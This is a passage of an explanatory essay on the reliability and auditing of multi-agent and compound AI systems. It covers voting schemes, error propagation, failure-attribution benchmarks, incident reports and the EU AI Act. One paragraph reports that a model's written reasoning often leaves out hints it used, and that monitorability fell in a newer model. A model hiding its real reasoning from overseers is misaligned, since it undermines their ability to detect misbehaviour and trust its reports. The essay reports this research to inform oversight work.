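Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. This is the worst case, because the wrong votes all go to one rival. The chance that the right answer wins the vote is then

P(step) = 1 / ( 1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ )

and the chance of getting all s steps right is this number to the power s. If p = 0.99, then (1 − p)/p is 1/99, so each extra vote of lead makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely:

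| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong step | Wrong steps expected in 1,048,575 | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 98.9% |

Raising the required lead, k, from 3 to 4 votes increases the average number of votes per step from about 3.1 to 4.1. This third more work makes a task that would probably fail almost certain to succeed. In general, the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

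This is affordable only if the steps are small. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, two responses would rarely agree on all of them. For the same p and k, the cost formula gives a total about 23,000 times higher than with single moves.

In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model, with k = 3, and it made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. A lead of three was enough because the model's error rate was closer to 1 in 1,000 than to 1 in 100. At 1 in 1,000, the chance of a perfect run rises to about 99.9%.

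That calculation assumes that repeated answers to the same step fail independently. If they did, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two steps in the whole run. Both were wrong on many more steps when the researchers kept very long responses and repaired badly formatted ones. Error rates rose to around 10% in responses longer than about 700 tokens, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused and kept going over the same problem. Discarding such responses removed many of the shared errors, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

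More votes can't fix a step that the model usually gets wrong. If the right answer has a probability of 40%, it wins the vote 23% of the time with k = 3 and 16% with k = 4. One such step among the million would probably make the whole run fail.

The Towers of Hanoi is a favourable case in other ways. The designers knew the steps in advance, and every step was of the same kind. The prompt contained a correct strategy, and the only other thing the model needed was a short description of the disks. The researchers could compare two answers character by character. They also knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure the error rate before paying for a full run. A short program can solve the puzzle without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, and say that they wanted to study reliable execution rather than find a solution.

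Most of these advantages disappear when an agent has to plan its own work. Recursive Language Models also rely on dividing a task into small calls, but the main model has to decide how to divide it. If it divides the task badly, voting makes the individual answers more reliable but doesn't fix the division. Meyerson and colleagues have tried letting agents propose and vote on the division too, and report promising results on multiplying large numbers.

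### How the arrangement of agents matters

Agents can also check one another less formally, by debating or by reporting to a coordinator. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, repairing software and crafting objects in Minecraft. One model was no longer available for two of the sets, leaving 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. The tools, prompts and computing budget stayed the same across arrangements.

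In the independent arrangement, agents work separately and a final step joins their reports without comparing them. In the centralised arrangement, a coordinator divides the work and checks the results. In the decentralised arrangement, agents debate with one another. The hybrid arrangement has a coordinator but also allows some direct discussion between agents.

The best arrangement depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, agents could look into news, company filings and business operations in parallel, and central coordination raised average success from 34.9% to 63.1%. In crafting, all four multi-agent arrangements did worse than a single agent, and success fell from 56.8% with a single agent to 17.0% with independent agents. To make a stone wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall. A coordinated team had one agent research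 the recipe and another check the inventory, although a lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Averaged over all six sets of tasks, several agents did no better than one.

The best-known numbers from this work are its error amplification factors, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centrally coordinated ones. It would be easy to conclude that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent. The table compares the factors with the increase in failed tasks, which follows from the average success rates:

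| Arrangement | Average success (%) | Error amplification factor | Failed tasks compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

A single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, so even a system that failed every task would have only 1.9 times as many failures. In the latest version of the paper, Kim and colleagues explain that the large factors are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They put the increase in failed tasks at a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. They also report that arrangements with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more.

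This still suggests that checking helps, though by much less. The result isn't evidence against MAKER's separate calls, because MAKER compares their answers and the independent arrangement doesn't. Checking can also introduce errors. Misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments affected 1.8% of cases with central coordination but 12.4% in the hybrid arrangement, which had the most complicated communication rules.

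Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula with 20 parameters to predict a system's success rate from the model, the task and the arrangement. It explained about 37% of the variation (R² = 0.373) on combinations that weren't used to fit it. A much simpler formula, using only the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explained 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little. The error amplification factor had no statistically significant effect by itself, which Kim and colleagues interpret as a sign that inefficiency matters more than the spread of errors. But each arrangement has only one value for each measurement, and five arrangements are too few to separate the effects of so many measurements convincingly.

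The formula was better at choosing an arrangement than at predicting its success rate. It picked the best arrangement for 87% of new combinations, compared with 54% for a formula based on the model's ability alone. But these combinations came from sets of tasks used to fit the formula, and Kim and colleagues found success rates on a new set hard to predict. They also suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but after accounting for the similarity of results within each set of tasks, they treat this only as a tendency.

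### Measuring how each agent passes errors on

A single factor for a whole arrangement of agents can't show which agent spreads a mistake. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) present REPA, a method that measures how each agent responds to errors and combines the measurements to predict what the whole system will do.

They run a workflow twice on the same question, once normally and once with an error added to the information the agents receive. Another language model, the observer, compares the two runs. It scores how much each agent's input and output have changed, from 0 to 1, in four respects: factual errors, invented content, faithfulness to sources and irrelevance. REPA then fits two sets of weights for each agent:

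change in input = A × (changes in the source and in incoming messages)

change in output = M × change in input

A describes how errors reach the agent, and M describes how the agent responds to them. With four kinds of error, A and M are matrices, so the model can also represent an agent that receives a wrong fact and responds by inventing further details.

Suppose a researcher agent reads a document and sends notes to a writer agent, and we track only factual errors. Someone changes a date in the document, which changes the researcher's input by 0.5. The researcher passes on 80% of any change, so its notes change by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The notes affect the writer's input with a weight of 0.9, so that input changes by 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The writer passes on half of that, so the final answer changes by 0.18.

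If the writer also reads the document, the error has a second route. Suppose the document affects the writer's input directly with a weight of 0.3:

writer's input: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.51

final answer: 0.5 × 0.51 = 0.255

An engineer can also use the model to decide what to improve. Halving the researcher's response from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces the change in the final answer from 0.255 to 0.165. Halving the writer's response instead reduces the change to about 0.13, because both routes pass through the writer. In a larger workflow, REPA adds up the contributions of all routes in the same way.

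Yu and colleagues tested the method with three Qwen models in six workflows, mainly on questions that require information from several documents. They fitted the weights on some questions and predicted the changes on others, measuring only the initial error in each new case. They then ranked the experimental conditions by how strongly the final output responded. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.84 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the initial error without accounting for the agents in between, had a correlation of 0.47.

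The sizes of the changes were much harder to predict than their order. REPA's average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly below direct regression's 0.25 to 0.26. In a further test on ten subjects, rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and average errors from 0.02 to 0.49.

The comparison with direct regression may also overstate REPA's advantage. In some conditions, every agent that read the shared input received the error, while in others only one agent did. REPA used separate weights for these two cases, but the direct regression used the same weights for both. Some of REPA's advantage may therefore come from using information about where the error entered, rather than from measuring each agent. A separate direct regression for each case would have been a fairer comparison.

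An error in the shared input lowered the accuracy of the multi-agent workflows by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error given to only one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. An agent with the correct information can catch another agent's mistake, but not if they have all received the same false statement.

REPA predicts changes in content, which aren't the same as failures. An agent may rewrite its whole argument and still give the right answer, or change one digit and get it wrong. The linear weights also poorly fit some ways of combining agents. If three agents decide by majority vote, one wrong vote doesn't change the result but two do, while a linear model has to give each wrong vote a share of the effect.

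The scores are also somewhat uncertain. For these predictions, the researchers gave the observer information about the error they had added, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence. Yu and colleagues later checked observers under a different procedure, but acknowledge that this doesn't validate the earlier scores. They also tested only one family of models, in workflows whose structure was fixed in advance. The results are good evidence that local measurements can help rank risks in such systems, but not that they can predict how often a system will fail.

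### The same rate by different routes

In many systems, an error can also change which parts run. *QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) studied this in two commercial conversational systems and a public question-answering system. For each link between two parts, it divides the change in the later part's output by the change in the earlier part's output. A link amplifies changes if its average ratio is above 1 and absorbs them if the average is below 1.

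In one of the commercial systems, multiplying these ratios along a route gave a fairly good estimate of the ratio for the whole route. The ratio was 0.857 for the link from the program that classified the user's message to the planner, and 1.069 for the link from the planner to the program that wrote the reply. Their product is 0.916, and the measured ratio for the whole route was 0.879.

But an average can hide how a link usually behaves. The link from the program that reworded queries to the document search had an average ratio of 1.13 and a median of 0.65. It usually shrank changes and occasionally amplified them several times over, so the slight amplification that the average suggests was rare. Ratios of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 3, for example, would average 1.125 even though three of the four changes shrink.

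The researchers then altered the output of individual parts in the same system and checked whether the system took a different path, for example by searching again or using another tool. Rewording the query changed the path in 37.5% of cases, and changing the label for the type of message changed it in 36.5%.

The two changes reached the planner by different routes. The new wording led the system to retrieve different documents. The planner's output then changed by only about 0.01, but the change included a category that determines what the system does next. The new label affected the planner directly and changed its output by about 0.27, which changed the final reply considerably. Making the search less sensitive to wording might address the first problem, but it would do little about the second.

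A system can take a different path and still give a good answer, so these percentages aren't failure rates. They probably also overstate how often the path would change in ordinary use, because Nilayam and Nayak chose 115 messages that were already close to a change of path, and most of the new wordings were very different from the originals. The classification of links also depends on choices such as the search method. When the researchers replaced that method in the public system, three links with ratios fairly close to 1 moved from one side of 1 to the other.

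The planner's small but decisive change is a problem for any method that relies on small changes having small effects. It also shows that the interaction between parts can be unreadable even when each part is readable. The planner's output was a labelled record that anyone could inspect, and the two versions were almost identical, but a difference in one field changed what the system did next.

### When a better part makes a worse system

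A system can get worse when one of its parts improves, even though the better part should pass on fewer errors. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) call such changes self-defeating improvements in *Fixes That Fail*. They showed that improving one machine-learning model can harm the models that use its output, even after engineers retrain those models. They also found the effect in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras.

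The simplest case involves no retraining. Suppose the bank's extractor always returns an income 100 too low, and the decider has learned to approve loans at 1,900 when the true requirement is 2,000, so the two errors cancel. If an engineer corrects the extractor without changing the decider, the bank starts lending to people who earn only 1,900.

Retraining the decider would fix this, but it can't fix every case. Compare two extractors:

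- The old one is always exactly 100 too low, so its average error is 100.
- The new one is exactly right on 90% of payslips and wrong by 500 on the other 10%, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Its average error is only 50.

The new extractor scores better because its errors are smaller, but the score doesn't measure whether a decider can correct them. A decider can learn to add 100 to every figure from the old extractor and recover the true income each time. It can't identify which of the new extractor's figures are wrong, so some people near the limit will get the wrong decision however long the decider trains.

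This limits one of the main benefits of modularity. Parnas wanted programmers to change one module without touching the others, which works if the interface specifies everything the other modules rely on. A trained model may rely on regularities that nobody specified, including the usual mistakes of a connected module. The concept bottleneck models that got worse after a correct intervention had a similar problem, because their second stage had adapted to the first stage's errors.

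Teams therefore need to test the whole system when they choose its parts and again after changing one, even if that part has clearly improved. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, cite Chen and colleagues' finding that choosing the best model for each job separately doesn't necessarily produce the best system.

### Reports from working systems

Paul and Nandy also collected 150 incident reports to find out how compound systems fail in practice. In one company, a scheduled job rebuilt a document index with a new embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that a program can find similar ones. Nobody updated the model that did the same for users' questions, so the two sets of vectors no longer matched. The search still returned documents, mostly irrelevant ones, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. The problem lasted nine days, until a user complained.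 Each part was still doing its own job, so testing either one alone could easily have missed the fault.

The catalogue sorts the incidents into 23 types in five groups:

| Where the failure began | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Retrieving information | 38 |
| Generating text | 31 |
| Using tools | 29 |
| Coordinating the parts | 28 |
| Passing data between parts | 24 |

In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing plausible but wrong output. Teams took an average of 4.2 days to notice such failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In 34% of the incidents, a failure grew as it passed through later parts.

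These percentages describe the collected reports, not how often such failures happen in general. Of the 150 reports, 97 came from public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from a few unnamed companies. Every incident had to have a documented cause and either affect users or alert the staff on call, so silent failures that nobody noticed are missing, and the true share of silent failures may be higher than 51%. Two researchers classified the incidents and reached a high level of agreement (0.84, where 1 is perfect), but only after two rounds of resolving their differences.

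At least one of the anecdotes is doubtful. According to the paper, a threshold of 0.85 became 0.85000000000000001 when passed between Python and TypeScript programs, failed a test for exact equality and caused the system to drop 23% of its results. Both languages normally store such numbers in the same 64-bit format, in which these two values are identical, so the test would have succeeded. The team may have had a similar problem with other numbers.

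The paper's figures for remedies come from one test system with six parts, which Paul and Nandy built. They deliberately caused each of the 23 types of failure and ran each test 100 times with and without a remedy. A circuit breaker, which stops calling a part after repeated errors and supplies a prepared response instead, reduced the average number of parts that a failure reached from 3.8 to 0.4. Strict rules for data formats prevented 92% of failures in passing data between parts. With three or more remedies, the average recovery time fell from 28.7 to 8.4 minutes.

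Paul and Nandy compared recovery time with that of a system that had only basic monitoring. They acknowledge that many teams already retry failed calls after increasing delays, but they didn't test their remedies against this practice. They also designed both the remedies and the faults, which probably made the remedies look more effective than they would be against unexpected failures. Even under these conditions, the checks on output quality missed 27% of the silent failures.

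## What can an auditor check when a system is made of parts?

A company's document search was broken for nine days, even though every part was working, because two parts used different versions of an embedding model. An auditor with a list of the versions in use could have spotted the mismatch without understanding either model. Dividing a system into parts makes checks like this possible, but passing them doesn't show that the whole system is safe.

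### Tracing one refused loan

Suppose an applicant complains that the bank refused her a loan. Her payslip shows an income of 2,100, and she needed 2,000. The bank stored what each part of its system passed on, so an auditor can work through the case:

1. The stored text reads "2,1OO", with two letters O in place of the zeros. The extractor returned 21, and the decider refused the loan.
2. The bank's list of versions shows that the supplier updated the extractor a week earlier. The auditor runs the old version on the same text and gets 2,100.
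3. The auditor tests the new extractor by itself on 1,000 other texts with the same misreading, and it fails on most of them.
4. The auditor puts the old extractor back, leaves everything else alone and reruns last month's applications to see how many decisions change.

If the bank had used a single network to go from scanned page to decision, the auditor could still have compared versions and tried other payslips. But the auditor would have had no intermediate record to read and could have replaced only the whole network.

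Replacing one part is less informative when the parts are agents, because an agent may behave differently each time it runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this with an outcome consistency score:

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of repeated runs in which the agent completes a task. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores 0.36. Another that always completes 80% of the tasks and never completes the rest scores 1, although both are 80% accurate. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability, which includes consistency, had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. They add that an agent's changing sequence of actions complicates compliance auditing. An auditor who swaps a part and sees a different decision therefore has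 to run both versions many times before concluding that the part made the difference.

### Sound parts in an unsafe system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system and that accidents can happen when every part works as specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, the craft's legs jolted as they unfolded, their sensors signalled a touchdown, and the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors behaved as engineers expected, and the software met its requirements, but nobody had written a requirement to ignore the early signal.

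The limits of testing parts separately follow from a simple inequality:

P(system fails) ≤ Σᵢ P(part i breaks its specification) + P(system fails although every part meets its specification)

Suppose tests show that each of the bank's three parts breaks its specification on at most 0.1% of applications. Then at most 0.3% of applications involve a broken specification, even if the errors are correlated. This evidence is useful if the test inputs resemble those the parts receive in use. But Leveson's accidents can happen when every part meets its specification, so testing parts individually can't put a limit on how often they occur. The bank's rule about second payslips, for example, led to too many loans although both parts followed their instructions.

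Part-by-part testing can miss a fault when a specification is incomplete. A good specification for the lander's software would have mentioned the jolt, but finding that omission requires someone to study how the legs, sensors and software affect one another. In Leveson's method, analysts start from the accidents people want to prevent and work out in which circumstances each action could cause one. At the bank, they would ask when an approval is unsafe and might then notice the effect of the second payslip, but the method depends on their thinking of the right circumstances.

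Testing the whole system covers both terms at once. If 3,000 randomly chosen applications all go through correctly, the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, because a system with that rate would pass all 3,000 only 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But the result doesn't show where a failure would come from, and the bank would have to repeat the test after replacing any part. Testing alone is also impractical for very rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues cite American aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Confirming that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, so engineers also need arguments about the design and its parts.

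### Who failed, and when?

After a failure, an auditor wants to know which part was responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the best-known test of whether language models can identify that part. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and people designed the other, a general-purpose system called Magentic-One. The tasks were practical questions, many of which required searching the web.

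The benchmark assigns each failure one "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, assuming the later steps adjust properly. In the case of the refused loan, correcting either the reader or the new extractor would have led to an approval. The reader came first, so by this definition it made the decisive error, even if restoring the old extractor is the easier repair.

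Three experts spent a total of 84 hours on the annotations. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers and settled these by discussion, so the benchmark's correct answers are partly matters of judgement.

GPT-4o was best at naming the agent when Zhang and colleagues showed it the whole log, and best at naming the step when they showed it one step at a time. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at naming the step fell to nearly zero.

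Later methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a language model map which steps used information from which earlier ones. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and where they spread, and chooses the decisive step. In one log, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another compared two rankings at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The table was correct, but the comparison had left out *Demon Slayer*, so DeFA identified step 16 as the decisive one, as the human experts had.

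| Method | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| Best GPT-4o method for each column (2025) | 53.5 | 14.2 |
| GLM-5.2, whole log at once (2026) | 62.5 | 17.9 |
| GLM-5.2 with DeFA (2026) | 72.3 | 52.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly, algorithm-built systems (2026) | 66.7 | 50.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly, Magentic-One (2026) | 82.1 | 35.7 |

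The rows aren't strictly comparable. The first two give equal weight to the algorithm-built systems and Magentic-One, while the GLM-5.2 rows pool all the failures. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the Opus 5 results, and the percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 failures.

DeFA's advantage is mostly in finding the exact step. If any step within three of the right one counts as correct, GLM-5.2 scores 71.7% with DeFA and 68.5% when it reads the whole log. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading the whole log does slightly better than DeFA by this measure. An engineer who is willing to read seven steps, the chosen one and three on either side, may therefore gain little from DeFA.

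Some methods score higher on other benchmarks. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trained a dedicated network that identified the right agent in 81.0% of failures on the TracerTraj benchmark, but the right step in only 63.3%.

Identifying which agent is at fault seems more reliable across many failures than for a single one. In the 2025 experiments, all three ways of using GPT-4o correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in Magentic-One, even though they made many mistakes on individual logs. A company could use such a result to decide which agent to improve, but it would not be enough for an applicant contesting a single refusal, who needs to know which agent was at fault in her own case.

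### Do the scores measure diagnosis?

A method can also score well on these benchmarks without analyzing what went wrong. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents that stopped before finishing a task and gave no sign of an error. A rule that always picks the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data, because that step was usually labeled as the point of failure. They recommend reporting how much a method outperforms the best rule of this kind. The methods they tested did no better than the best such rule on failures where the agent gave up, although several published systems clearly outperformed it on other data.

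Their explanation for the pattern raises a more basic problem. They replayed each failed run, looking for an action that put the goal out of reach, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have succeeded. Blaming the last step in those runs is a convention, because the agent failed by not taking the steps that remained.

Benchmarks with artificial errors have a different weakness because a planted error can leave clues to its location. Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, instructs an agent to make a mistake at one step and then lets the run continue, so the error's location is known. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in one of the benchmark's systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on these runs found the error at least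 99.7% of the time. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by 4 and 9 points.

DeFA identifies the right step in 80.3% of a sample from Who&When Pro. It uses models without special training, so the missing reasoning probably doesn't explain this score. Planted errors may still be easier to recognise than natural ones. On another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, a classifier given only the words of the current step found 65.7% of planted errors but 20.0% of natural ones.

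### Following a disturbance through a pipeline

Who&When starts from failures that have already happened. An auditor can also cause small disturbances on purpose and watch which parts react. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) developed a method for this in *SETA* because tests of a whole system can't locate a fault, while tests of separate parts miss faults that arise from how the parts interact. Their main example is a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, in which a detector finds objects beside the track and sends certain kinds to specialised classifiers, such as one that reads speed signs.

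1. SETA runs the system on a photograph and records which parts ran, what each received and what each returned.
2. It alters the photograph, for example by adding artificial fog, and runs the system again.
3. It checks each part's two outputs against rules that should hold whatever the right answer is. The sign reader, for instance, must return the same speed both times.
4. It repeats this for many photographs and alterations, then calculates a share of the blame for each part.

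The calculation is

FCᵢ = (runs in which part i broke its rules) / (runs in which any part broke its rules)

αᵢ = FCᵢ / Σⱼ FCⱼ

Suppose the detector broke a rule in 120 runs and the sign reader in 60, both broke one in 30 of those runs, and no other part broke any. At least one part then broke a rule in 150 runs, so the FC scores are 120/150 = 0.8 for the detector and 60/150 = 0.4 for the sign reader. The detector gets two thirds of the blame and the sign reader one third.

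The method takes little work because nobody has to label the photographs. But the rules test consistency instead of correctness, so a detector that misses the same signal in clear weather and in fog passes. The rules for the detector also require only that the objects it finds in the altered photograph be among those it found in the original, so a detector that finds nothing in fog passes too. The sign reader then never runs on the foggy photograph, and the published algorithm counts that difference as a failure of the sign reader. The algorithm can therefore attribute one part's error to a later part.

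In the railway system, the detector had the highest score for all ten alterations that Chowdhury and D'Souza report, including 0.45 for fog. These scores are hard to interpret because shares of the blame should add up to 1, but they add up to about 0.10 for one kind of noise and 1.05 for brightness. In a second test, on three image classifiers, SETA estimated each one's accuracy to within two percentage points. It identified a custom network as the worst, but VGG16 had a slightly lower true accuracy (79.84%, against 80.00% for the custom network).

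Chowdhury and D'Souza describe their scores as correlational. The detector and the sign reader both get blame whether fog causes their errors independently or the detector's error causes the sign reader's. To separate these cases, an auditor could give the sign reader the original cropped image during the foggy run and see whether it then reads the sign correctly.

### Messages as records

All these methods depend on what the system stored. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that complete execution records significantly improve attribution and that being able to replay a run improves it further. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark behind that result stores the full input to every action, the output, any tool use, and the agents' configuration. A log of only the agents' messages leaves out the instructions and documents the agents were responding to.

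Messages between parts can be a more complete record than a single model's account of its own reasoning. If the decider receives only the income figure, that figure must contain everything the decider learned from the extractor. A single model, however, can reach its answer in ways that never appear in its written explanation. The messages lose this advantage if the parts also share a memory or files that nobody logs.

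A complete record of a message doesn't explain why the sender wrote it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

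A model used as an auditor can also leave things out. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small language models as they processed failure logs. For one Qwen model, the classifier found the decisive step in 47.6% of logs from the algorithm-built systems, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models hold information that their answers leave out. But the classifiers learned from labelled failures, so they may have picked up where errors usually occur.

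Parts can also exchange vectors that people can't read directly, as in document search. An auditor can still replace a vector with one from another case and see how the next part responds, as researchers do with activity inside a network. Readable messages need the same kind of test, because an income figure such as 2,300 can reflect the type of contract without showing it.

### Parts from different suppliers

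An auditor needs access to the parts to run such tests, and the company under audit may not have that access. A supplier's interface hides the inner workings of its product from the buyer, much as Parnas wanted modules to hide theirs from other programmers.

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (Widder and Nafus, 2023) reports interviews with 27 AI engineers, many of whom considered ethical problems to be outside their responsibility or their power. The developer of a general component can attribute harm to how customers use it, while those customers can say the developer should have made it safe. The paper connects these attitudes with modularity, which encourages people to treat whatever lies beyond an interface as someone else's responsibility.

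*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see along its supply chain. The bank may know who sold it the extractor but not which company trained the model inside. The supplier may not know that a bank uses the figures to refuse loans. Even if every company answers an auditor's questions truthfully, nobody may be able to describe the whole system.

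The problem grows when companies' agents deal with one another directly. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguish three situations:

| Situation | Who sets the rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | A company's internal claims system |
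| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on common rules | A marketplace where companies' agents trade |
| Open environment | No central authority | Agents that meet on the public internet |

In an internal system, one organisation can require complete logs and shut down any agent. In a marketplace, its access to another company's records depends on the agreed rules. On the open internet, it may not know who runs the other agent. Reid and colleagues identify who can act on each risk, and they advise organisations to work out where their own control ends before they deploy an agent. Their categories concern control more than visibility, so a bank that governs all its own agents would probably fall under singular governance, even if it bought the models inside them and can't examine them.

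### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, addresses some of these gaps with legal duties. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness.

| Duty | Who has it | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Provider of a high-risk system | Describe how the components fit together, any pre-trained systems from third parties, and the tests; keep this for ten years |
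| Logging | Provider and user organisation | The system must record events automatically; each keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Supply agreements | Provider and its component suppliers | Agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs |
| Information about models | Provider of a general-purpose model | Explain its capabilities and limits to companies that build on it |

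A company can also become the provider, with all the provider's duties, by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying it. Suppliers of free and open-source components don't need a written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the other duties in the table have been delayed. According to the National Law Review's article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

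The documentation duty suits systems made of parts fairly well, because it requires an account of how the components feed into one another. The logging duty is vaguer. Logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. The Act doesn't specify whether a bank must keep every message between its models or only the final decisions. Six months may also be too short, since a borrower could default years after getting the loan, although other laws may require a bank to keep records longer.

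It is also unclear when replacing one model counts as a substantial modification. The Act's definition covers changes that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affect whether the system complies with the law. If a supplier quietly updates the model behind the extractor, the bank may not be able to tell whether the change meets that definition until it retests the whole system. A better score for the new model wouldn't be enough to tell, because a self-defeating improvement makes one part better but the whole system worse.

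A company has to know its suppliers in advance to sign supply agreements with them. If its agent finds another company's agent online and uses it for a single task, the two companies may have no such agreement. The Act also doesn't make clear whether the second agent counts as a component of the first company's system, a separate system or a source of information.
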